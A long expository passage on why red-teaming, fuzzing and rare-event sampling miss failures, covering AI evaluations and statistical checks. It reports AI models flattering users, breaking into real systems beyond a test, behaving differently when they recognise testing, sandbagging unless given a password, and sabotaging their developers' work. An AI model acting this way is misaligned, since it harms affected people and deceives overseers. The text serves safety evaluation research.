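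OpenAI also says that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model flatter users. In some cases the model's memory of a user's earlier chats made the flattery worse. A test that starts every conversation from scratch cannot reach failures that depend on this memory, just as Mozilla's separate fuzzers could not reach BigSig.

The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery as such. OpenAI weighed this against the good test results and launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, by Sunday early use had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began to withdraw the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a weekend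 of ordinary use produced more evidence than any test could have.

### Judges that miss the failure

Even when the generator writes a conversation that makes the target fail, the red team will miss the failure if the judge doesn't detect it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the success criteria it is supposed to apply, and note that it is often a highly imperfect version of them. Some judges only search the answer for certain phrases. A judge that counts any answer containing a refusal as safe will pass answers that refuse first and then comply.

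If the judge catches a known share of failures, the measured failure rate can be corrected by dividing it by that share. For example, if the judge catches half of them, a true rate of 2% is measured as 1%, and doubling the measured rate corrects it. But the share has to be known for each kind of failure. A judge might catch 95% of the failures in a validation set and none of a kind that the set left out, in which case no multiplier can correct the measured rate of zero for that kind.

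Judges can also err in the other direction, scoring an attack as a success when no harm occurred. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are themselves models that an optimised attack can fool. A high attack success rate may therefore be wrong too, but anyone who reads the answers scored as successes will find the errors. Finding overlooked failures means reading the answers that passed, and there are usually far more of those.

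A search through old records can miss failures in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An AI agent had chosen which transcripts to scan, and it missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August 2026 while collecting material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it still depends on what the first pass flagged and on Claude's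 ability to recognise misconduct by Claude.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bridge or an image library, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in 1,000, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Its failure rate under test is then one in 100,000. A run of 30,000 tests has a 74% chance of finding nothing, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 10,000, ten times below the real rate. If the model recognises every test, the failure region is excluded. In the terms used so far, this is only another case of testing on the wrong distribution, since whatever gives the test away is part of the input. The trouble is that testers may not know what gives it away, so they can't easily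 remove it. (Models with deliberately planted triggers pose a similar problem, except that somebody knows the trigger.)

Models do not always behave better when they are in a test or believe they are. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into real systems. Its belief that nothing was real may have made its behaviour worse.

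A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to interpret. The institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the rate of such runs is roughly 11% to 35% for this exercise under these conditions.

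The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A red team that had only asked the model for its opinion would therefore have been reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate alone does not show whether they behave better or are better at spotting tests.

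Training can make this worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. As with the stale prompt file, the model may have learned the answers, but it may also have learned to recognize a test.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's assessments

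In 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, twice reviewed Anthropic's own account of how dangerous its models are. Both times it broadly agreed with the conclusion but doubted the evidence.

The earlier review, by METR (2026), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the people it works for. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal bad behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more of the same kind.

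METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use has the advantage of containing no test for the model to recognise, but it reveals only incidents that somebody notices, and it may not represent the use that carries the most risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use of its models. A clean record with the public is weaker evidence of how a model would behave inside Anthropic.

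That August report argues, partly on the basis of the alignment assessment, that severe misalignment present in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its stated limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and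 based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The important doubt about any reassuring result is whether the method would have detected a high risk. Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the method always gives a reassuring result when the risk is low, and also does so 80% of the time when it is high, then a reassuring result should lower that 10% to about 8%. If the method missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result would lower it to about 1%. You can't determine which kind of method you have from the attack success rate or its error bar.

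### Finding faults without measuring them

Most red teams could fairly say that they never set out to estimate $p$. In the chat assistant example, the collapsed generator gave a useless estimate, but it found a real fault, and fixing that fault prevented 200 failures a day. Nasr and colleagues' attacks exposed weaknesses in 12 defences that no survey of ordinary traffic would have found.

A single confirmed failure is also much more reliable evidence than a failure rate, because it doesn't depend on the generator's distribution and anyone can check it. The human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition made 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another. Any one of these attacks is enough to show that the defence it beat can fail, without a confidence interval.

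The defence of red teaming is weaker once a team stops finding failures. Developers often repair a fault by training on the prompts that exposed it, so the same generator, or a similar one, then finds fewer failures. The lower attack success rate doesn't by itself show whether the model has fewer faults or whether its remaining faults lie outside what the generator tests. At that point, it makes more sense to change the generator, the list of harms or the red-teamers than to run more attacks.

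OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the sycophancy case. It added sycophancy to its release tests, which covers a known fault. It also committed to blocking a launch based on testers' impressions even when the measurements look good, which gives it some chance of catching faults its tests don't cover.

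## What checks on the sampler's own output can detect

A tester who suspects a missed region will usually look first at the record of the run: the inputs, the outcomes and, for an importance sampler, the weights. Several standard statistical checks can find real problems in this record, but none can reliably reveal a region the sampler was unlikely to enter.

### Why the record is the same until the sampler enters the region

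Suppose two systems behave identically on every input outside some region $R$, but in $R$ one fails and the other passes. We test both with the same sampler and the same random numbers, a technique called coupling.

1. The first input depends only on the random numbers, so both systems get the same one.
2. If that input lies outside $R$, both systems respond identically, and the two records still match.
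3. The sampler chooses its next input from the record and further random numbers. Both match, so the next input is the same too.

The records stay identical until the sampler first enters $R$. Let $\rho$ be the probability that it does so during the run. A check is any rule that turns a record into an alarm or no alarm, so its verdicts on the two systems can differ only in runs that enter $R$:

$$P(\text{alarm if } R \text{ fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{alarm if } R \text{ passes}) + \rho$$

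Step 3 lets the sampler use its record in any way, so the argument also applies to fuzzers, subset simulation and a red team that retrains its generator after every success.

For the cladding panel with the proposal centred on 4, each draw has probability $1.3\times10^{-12}$ of landing among the suction failures, so over 10,000 draws $\rho$ is at most $1.3\times10^{-8}$. A check that falsely flags 5% of panels with sound clips will therefore flag at most 5.0000013% of panels with weak clips.

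$R$ must include every input on which the two records could differ. If weak clips bend before they let go, and the engineer records the bending, the records can differ long before anything breaks. Recording more than pass or fail can therefore make $\rho$ much larger, but it doesn't help with clips that fail without warning.

*Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (Brown, 2026) uses this coupling to show that a common kind of Markov chain can pass its convergence checks and still be wrong. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026), which studies neural networks trained to sample from a given distribution, proves a related result. After any finite number of evaluations at finite precision, another distribution always exists that looks the same at every point evaluated but has nearly all its probability elsewhere. A tester can rule it out only with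 knowledge from outside those evaluations, such as a limit on how abruptly the system can change.

### Checks on the weights

The table shows the usual checks on typical runs of 10,000 draws for the panel. The first proposal misses the suction failures, so its estimate is 44 times too low. The second covers both kinds of failure, and its estimate is correct.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Centred on 4 only | Centred on 4 and −3 |
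|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | High | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Effective sample size | Low | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Largest recorded value's share of the total | Above 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Pareto tail index, failing draws only | Above 0.7 | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| Pareto tail index, all draws | Above 0.7 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.7 |

The relative error is a good guide to the noise among the failures the sampler found. But it depends on an estimate of the variance, and L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues note in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the probability itself. The largest weights dominate the variance, and a run is often least likely to contain those weights.

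Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that stopping when the estimated variance is small is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably be below it at some number of draws that is the same for every problem, however hard. The theorem's upper bound on this number is impractically large (about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1), and they have no proof for the self-normalised versions that people generally use. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often the check fails in practice.

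The effective sample size asks how many equally weighted draws would be as informative as the unequal ones in the record. If $z_i$ is the value recorded for draw $i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum z_i\right)^2}{\sum z_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if a single draw dominates and $n$ if all the values are equal. For a failure probability, it gives no information beyond the relative error, whose square is exactly $1/n_{\text{eff}} - 1/n$.

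People more often compute the effective sample size from the weights of a sampler that is meant to reproduce a whole distribution. Xu built a sampler that matched one of a distribution's eight peaks exactly and left out the other seven. Its effective sample size was at least 98% of the maximum, although it missed 87% of the probability. The check did detect a different fault, dropping to 14% when a sampler reached all 32 peaks of another distribution but put 64% of the probability in the wrong places. Effective sample size measures how well a sampler fits the places it reaches. Choosing between samplers by this number can therefore favour one that has collapsed onto a single peak, as *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) warns about networks that sample the shapes of molecules.

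Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, propose counting how many of a sampler's proposals are distinct. On a distribution with five peaks, the effective sample size was 79% with one proposal on each peak and 73% with all five proposals on the same peak, while their count fell from 5 to 1. The count would therefore detect proposals that had drifted together. But six proposals in two groups of three scored 2, and that score doesn't indicate that there are three more peaks.

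Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated simulations and accepting a run if the average is below, say, 1%. They also give a counterexample. Suppose the proposal picks evenly from a million points, one of which holds half of the target's probability. A run of 1,000 draws misses that point 99.9% of the time. All its weights are then equal, so the largest share is 0.1%, well below the threshold.

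The Pareto tail index is more ambitious because it extrapolates. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the largest weights in a run (the top 300 of 10,000) and fit a curve to the amount $y$ by which they exceed a threshold:

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{k\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ is the tail index. If $k$ is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues found the estimates too unreliable to use. The index can therefore indicate a risk of enormous weights before one appears, provided they continue a trend in the weights already drawn.

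On the panel there is no such trend among the failing draws. Their weights are at most 0.00034, the weight at 4, and the largest ones cluster just below that limit, so the fitted index is negative. Extrapolating that tail would not reach the suction failures, whose weights are 490 million or more. If the engineer fits the weights of all the draws instead, the index is well above 0.7 and the warning appears. But these weights don't depend on which inputs fail, so the same warning would appear if the clips were sound. It also appears for the correct two-centre proposal, because both proposals rarely draw the ordinary pressures near zero.

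### How accuracy can stop improving

Choi and Glynn's 2025 paper explains why a relative error can look good too early. The draws that dominate the estimate may appear long before the draws that dominate its variance. Between those two points, the measured relative error is small, so anyone who stops sampling when it reaches a target value will stop then.

They propose a different measure, the logarithmic relative accuracy. Their setting is the average of $m$ independent random terms, with a number of draws that grows as $e^{rm}$. The accuracy is the exponent $\lambda$ for which the estimate's true relative error shrinks roughly as $e^{-\lambda m}$. In one of Choi and Glynn's examples, the terms are standard normal, failure means an average above 1 or below −1.2, and the sampler draws terms with mean 1. Their formula then reduces to

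$$\lambda(r) = \min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}r,\;\; 0.22 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; r - 2.42)\right\}$$

The first expression is the usual error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. The second comes from the lower side, which the sampler hardly ever reaches. With ten terms, the error falls until about 80 draws and then stays near 11% until about 30 billion. Throughout this plateau, the relative error measured in the run keeps shrinking. The formula ignores factors that matter at this size. The lower side's exact share of the failures is 9%, and the sampler lands there on average once in about 600 billion draws.

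The theory assumes independent terms with thin tails and the same proposal for every term, and it applies in the limit of large $m$. More importantly, the formula requires the complete failure set. An engineer who didn't know about failures below −1.2 would calculate $\lambda = r/2$, the value for an efficient sampler, at every sample size. The measure is therefore better for comparing proposals on a well-understood problem than for checking a run on a black box.

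In the limit, a sampler that hasn't reached the important failures should give an estimate that is too low but rises as the sample grows. So if the estimate still climbs with each tenfold increase in draws, the run is too short. If it has levelled off, it may be right, or it may have temporarily stalled below the true value.

### Chains that agree with one another

Users of Markov chains often run several and check that they agree. The standard statistic is $\hat R$ ("R-hat"). For chains of length $L$, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' means:

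$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{L-1}{L} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

If the chains explore the same region, their means are close and $\hat R$ is near 1. Common cut-offs are 1.1 and 1.01. If four long chains explore the panel's failing inputs, with two staying on the inward side and two on the suction side, $\hat R$ is about 18, far above either cut-off. If all four stay on the inward side, $\hat R$ is about 1.

In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018), five chains that started on one of a distribution's two peaks passed a much stricter $\hat R$ cut-off, about 1.002, after 4,100 steps, although none had found the second peak. Brown proves that if the chance that any chain proposes a point in the missed region shrinks to zero, and the chains converge on the distribution without that region, then the probability that they pass approaches 1, even though every chain's average is wrong.

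Improved versions of $\hat{R}$ compare chains more thoroughly, but this helps only if at least one chain is in the region that the others missed. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, show that the traditional statistic fails when chains differ in their spread or have heavy tails, and replace the values with ranks. *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) gives an example in which chains with three differently shaped distributions still pass the rank version because their centres and typical deviations match. If a chain has reached the missed region, comparing the chains in pairs, as *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) proposes, also helps because it sorts them into groups by the region they explore.

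### Discovery curves that flatten

Another common check is to plot how many failure regions the search has found and stop when the curve goes flat. If one search finds region $j$ with probability $\alpha_j$, the expected number of regions found in $n$ independent searches is

$$\sum_j \left[1 - (1-\alpha_j)^n\right]$$

The curve is flat when every region is either easy to find ($\alpha_j$ well above $1/n$) or almost impossible to find at this budget ($\alpha_j$ well below $1/n$). The Good-Turing estimate measures the slope of such a curve, so it can also be near zero while regions remain unfound.

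Xu's method looks for a distribution's peaks from many random starts and compares the results with those from a quarter as many. It reports the search as stable only if the number of peaks and their total probability each grew by less than 10%, and peaks found only once hold less than 5% of the probability. In 60 tests on problems with known answers, it reported 16 searches as stable, and for 15 of them the estimate of the missing probability was accurate to within 0.01. But Xu also describes a search in which 32 starts found only four of eight peaks, the same four that 8 starts had found. Neither the number of peaks nor their total probability had grown, yet the estimate was wrong by 0.29.

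With 1,024 starts, every search that Xu's check approved was accurate. This is encouraging for problems like those tested, which had at most 32 peaks. Xu did not calibrate the thresholds for other kinds of problems, and treats a flat curve only as a lack of evidence against the search.

### When repeated runs help

On Breitung's two-load frame, 77 of 100 subset simulation runs missed the main failure region. If each new run has a 77% chance of missing it, five independent runs will all miss it with probability $0.77^5$, or 27%, and ten with probability 7%. A run that misses the region typically gives an estimate hundreds of times lower than a run that reaches it, so about 73% of the time the five runs will disagree enough to reveal the problem.

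The gain from repeating a run depends on the chance that a single run misses, which a tester normally doesn't know. The steered query test misses the mixed-alphabet fault in 99.7% of runs, so ten runs would all miss it 97% of the time. We would expect five estimates to agree whether the sampler always finds the region or never does.

Repeated runs can also miss the region for the same reason. Suppose 70% of possible starting points lead away from the region every time, and the other 30% lead away from it in 23% of runs. A run with a randomly chosen start then misses 77% of the time, the same rate as on the frame. The probability that ten runs all miss is 7% if each start is chosen separately, but 70% if the runs share one start.

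Repeating a run with the same random seed and settings only reproduces it, so the agreement adds no information. A shared scoring function can also mislead every run. With Breitung's S-shaped score, scaled up by 100, extra subset simulation runs would also mostly go to the wrong side of the system. The repeated runs of Parulekar and Liu's language-model method shared a fitted distribution, so they could agree closely on a wrong estimate.

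Widely dispersed starts help because a run that begins inside a failure region doesn't have to reach it from outside. On the panel whose clips fail without warning, only 1 start in 740 drawn from the operating distribution lands among the suction failures, so ten starts all miss 99% of the time. If the engineer triples the standard deviation of the starts, about one in six lands there, at −3 or below. Ten such starts all miss only 18% of the time, and twenty all miss 3% of the time. The engineer still has to use the operating distribution to estimate how probable the failures are.

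A sampler with many inputs has much more space to cover. Xu searched for the stable arrangements of a cluster of 13 atoms, of which there are about 1,500. Each of five searches with 6,000 random starts found fewer than 450 of them. The most probable arrangements were not easy to find, contrary to what Xu had expected. At high temperatures, the arrangements found from 500 starts had a combined probability only 3% to 4% as large as that of the arrangements found from 6,000.

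### Keeping the run that looks like an outlier

Suppose five runs on the two-load frame give four estimates near 0.0000003 and one of 0.0001. The mean of all five is 0.00002, reasonably close to the true value of 0.000032. A tester who drops the high estimate because it looks like a mistake, or who reports the median, would get 0.0000003, which is about 110 times too low.

The high run is the only one of the five that reached the main failure region. The method is accurate on average only if such runs are included. Without the 23 high runs, the mean of Kinnear and DiazDelaO's 100 estimates would have been around 0.0000003 instead of 0.000024. The median is an especially poor choice, because in 92% of sets of five runs, at least three get stuck.

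Clipping large weights can also hide evidence of a missed region within a single run. According to *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators*, all models in that field use weight clipping in practice to keep the weights at reasonable values. In one model, losing a molecular shape produced a very large weight, and clipping would have reduced the only number that indicated the loss.

On the panel, the rare run that draws a suction failure gives an impossible estimate of around 100,000. Its effective sample size is about 1 and its relative error is close to 100%, so these checks can detect the problem once the sampler has entered the region. The engineer should then find the input responsible and retest it. If the panel breaks, the failure is real, and the proposal needs a second centre at −3.

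## Planted failures and independent searches

A sampler centred on 4 almost never draws a suction pressure, but an ordinary run on the cladding panel doesn't show this. The engineer can expose the problem by planting a failure. The panel in these runs is a computer model, so the engineer can make it also break at any suction between 2 and 2.5, then repeat the 10,000 draws. The planted failure would occur 1.7% of the time in real use, but the run will almost certainly miss it. This shows the engineer that the sampler can miss failures under suction, though not whether the real panel has a fault there.

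Another check compares the failures found by two separate searches and uses the overlap to estimate how many both missed. Each check provides information that a single run can't, but relies on the assumption that the unknown failures resemble the known ones.

### Seeded errors and mutants

Harlan Mills proposed error seeding in the early 1970s as a way to estimate how many bugs are left in a program. One programmer adds known errors, and a colleague debugs the program without knowing which errors were added. The share of seeded errors the colleague finds is an estimate of the share of real errors found.

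*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives an example in which a program has 80 real errors and someone seeds 20 more. The debugger finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded. Those 6 are 30% of the seeded errors, so the 19 real errors found should also be about 30% of all real errors, which gives an estimate of 63. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105.

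Mutation testing automates the planting of faults. A tool creates many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, such as < replaced with <=. It runs the tests on each mutant and counts how many give a different result from the original program. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, connects this count to real faults through two assumptions: competent programmers write programs that differ only slightly from correct ones, and tests that catch small faults also catch the complex faults made up of them.

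The chapter's example is a program that converts line endings in text files. Seven test files exposed one of four mutants. One of the other three behaved exactly like the original, and no algorithm can always recognise such mutants. To catch another mutant, the chapter adds a file that mixes DOS and Unix line endings. The original program also failed on that file, which surprised the author, who had been using it regularly. Planting faults can therefore lead testers to real ones, even if the percentage of mutants caught is hard to interpret.

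### Injected and restored bugs

LAVA, a tool for testing bug finders, plants large numbers of memory errors in a program. It looks for input bytes that the program hardly uses and adds code that fails only if those bytes hold a particular value. According to *Chaff Bugs* (2018), every LAVA bug comes with an input that triggers it, so a fuzzer that doesn't find the bug has missed a real failure.

*EvilCoder* (2020) recounts that leading fuzzers did not find all the planted bugs in LAVA's first tests. Later tools did much better on LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix programs, one of which contains more than 2,000 planted bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) cites experiments in which fairly simple techniques found every bug in the set. The bugs all follow one pattern, which *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes as comparing a constant with a single value from the input. A fuzzer that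 watches comparisons can find all of these bugs and still miss one like the web server's padding fault.

Magma uses real bugs instead. Its developers take bugs from public reports, put them back into current versions of the programs, and add checks that record when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and when an input meets the conditions for the fault. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports 24-hour runs of three fuzzers on nine programs containing 127 such bugs. Together the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43, so at least 34 were in code that a fuzzer had executed without producing the fault. In an extreme case from the original experiments in *Magma* (2020), all seven fuzzers reached a bug in about 15 seconds, but only one triggered it within a week.

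A benchmark built from real bugs can still be biased. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of bugs that a random fuzzer found in a program with JSON input. Most of them would be in the code that reads JSON, since random inputs rarely get any further. The benchmark would then favour fuzzers that search that code over fuzzers that reach the program's own logic.

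### What follows from finding every planted failure

Suppose a search misses each failure of the planted kind with probability $\mu$. If the misses are independent and the search finds all $S$ planted failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit:

$$\mu \le 1 - 0.05^{1/S} \approx \frac{3}{S}$$

Finding 30 out of 30 planted failures puts an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate. For very small $S$ the approximation is useless, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% for three out of three.

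The limit holds only for failures like the planted ones. If the engineer plants 30 failures in narrow bands of inward pressure between 3 and 6, a run centred on 4 finds them all. The miss rate for inward failures is below 10%, with 95% confidence, but the estimate still leaves out 98% of $p$. If the engineer had chosen inward or outward at random for each band, the run would have missed about half the planted failures. So it's better to choose where to plant failures by a rule that doesn't depend on where the engineer expects them.

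The planted failures also have to be independent of one another. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector for AI runs that give the right answer by a defective process, such as skipping a cross-check. It caught all 50 planted cases and raised no false alarms in 207 clean runs. If those 207 runs were independent, they would limit the false-alarm rate to 1.4%, but they came from only 25 claims, which support a limit of about 11%. The 50 planted cases came from the same 25 claims, so they also limit the miss rate to about 11%, rather than the 6% that 50 independent cases would support.

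### Language models with planted behaviours

AI researchers train models to have a hidden behaviour, then ask people or automated agents to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) with one model that had a concealed reward-hacking objective. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used 56 models with 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess and gave an AI agent ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents tested on the model from Marks and colleagues and on ten other behaviours.

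Other games include harmless models, so a team can't win by flagging everything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three harmless models distracting quirks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), three of five models sabotaged Anthropic's work but were not trained to hide it.

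| Study | Who searched, and with what access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams, using several techniques, including study of the model's activations | Three teams found the objective |
| Anthropic, same model | AI agent with chat, a search of the training data and tools for reading activations | 13% of single runs succeeded, 42% with many agents pooled |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | AI agent holding hundreds of conversations | Seven found |
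| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team with prompts, transcripts and activations, 160 person-hours | One of five models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team, also allowed to train the models, 80 more person-hours | Two of five |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent's transcripts, two hours | Five of five |
| Treutlein and colleagues, no human | The AI agent's own scores and reports | One of three saboteurs |
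| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Same agent, plus a tool that writes varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% of runs |

Most of these samples are small. Catching seven out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Taylor and colleagues therefore decline to estimate a detection rate. In their first phase, the human team flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that underperformed. Training on a single correct answer later restored both underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing underperformance than for detecting it.

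The saboteur audit nearly failed for a different reason. The AI agent had recorded clear sabotage by all three models and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts, but its overall reports and average scores did not reflect this evidence for two of the models. The researcher recovered it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Judging the search only by its summaries would have made it look worse than it was, and a company that read only the summaries would have missed two saboteurs.

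### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

The detection rate depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had an average success rate across tools of 51.3% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the milder training against confessing it. The rate fell to 22.2% on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. No tool raised the agent's success rate on this harder group by more than about two percentage points.

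Some of these models may have shown the behaviour more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, largely ruled this out by adjusting the training until models with the same planted behaviour displayed it about equally often. They then tried methods that read a model's activations. One of these, a second model that describes the activations in words, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

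*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests one reason why planted behaviours can be too easy to find. Training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even in conversations about other subjects. A method can detect those traces and still be bad at finding behaviours that arose in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking that a test model's activations look natural before using it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behaviour in several ways, which would at least show how much the detection rate varies with the planting method.

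### Estimating a total from two searches

The 1977 report credits M. Hyman with a version of Mills's idea that doesn't require planting errors. Two people debug the same program independently, and the errors the first person finds serve as the seeded errors. This is capture-recapture, the method used in the animal surveys that led to the jackknife estimator.

Let the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ failures, with $m$ in common, and let $N$ be the unknown total. The second search found a share $m/n_1$ of the first search's failures. If those were no easier or harder for it than the rest, it found the same share of all failures, $n_2/N$. Setting the two equal gives

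$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two red teams find 30 and 24 failures, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is $30 \times 24 / 18 = 40$. Together the teams found $30 + 24 - 18 = 36$, so about four remain undiscovered.

If there are also 20 failures that neither team can reach, perhaps because they need a longer conversation than either team's software allows, the true total is 60 and 24 failures remain unknown. The lists still contain 30 and 24 failures with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40 and its usual standard error is still about 3. Importance sampling can underestimate a failure probability in the same way that this method underestimates the number of failures, without any sign of the error.

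The formula is also undefined when both searches find nothing, since it becomes zero divided by zero. The two scans of curl that found nothing would have given no indication of the six vulnerabilities that a third system then found.

### Blind spots that searchers share

Failures don't have to be completely unreachable to bias the estimate. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that the two searches find failure $i$. If the searches run separately, then with many failures

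$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\overline{ab}}$$

where the bars denote averages over all failures. If failures that are hard for one search are also hard for the other, $\overline{ab}$ is larger than $\bar a\,\bar b$ and the estimate is too low. Take 100 failures, of which each search finds the easy half with probability 0.8 and the hard half with probability 0.1. Each search finds about 45, with 32 or 33 in common, and the estimate is 62. That leaves about five to find, when there are really more than 40.

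If the half that is easy for one search is hard for the other, the overlap drops to 8 and the estimate rises to 253. The 1977 report describes this as the two debuggers "fishing in different waters". An overestimate is a safer error than an underestimate, and the two searches together find about 82 of the 100 instead of 57 or 58.

More searches allow better models. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions that allow for bugs that differ in how hard they are to find, testers who differ in skill, or both. For document inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. These models can correct for some differences in difficulty, but a failure that nobody can find adds nothing to the counts they use.

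Magma contains 127 restored bugs, a known total that can be used to check the simple formula. The fuzzer AFL++ triggered 40 of them, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Since all three together triggered only 43, AFL++ and Honggfuzz must have had at least 25 in common. The formula then gives at most $40 \times 28 / 25$, or about 45 bugs. Some of the others may be impossible to trigger through the benchmark's harnesses, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were. Adding two differently built fuzzers to AFL++ gained only three bugs, probably in part because each fuzzer ran for 24 hours on the same harnesses.

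AI searchers can share blind spots too. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to repair hardware designs that they hadn't written. Ten runs were imperfect, and each missed one or both of the same two defects and nothing else. Two runs that miss only the same defect produce identical lists, so the formula gives the number already found. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five language models from several companies looked for known flaws in a set of biology tasks. Together they found 95.8% of the flaws, counting partial matches, but all five missed the same ambiguous definition. Giving them summaries of how agents had performed the tasks did not help.

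### Choosing the second searcher

The second searcher should differ from the first in any component or setting that might have hidden a failure. For a fuzzer, this could be the harness, the size limit or the oracle. Two fuzzers that detect only crashes will both miss a flaw like Shellshock, however differently they mutate their inputs. For a red team, this could be the list of harms, the prompt generator or the judge.

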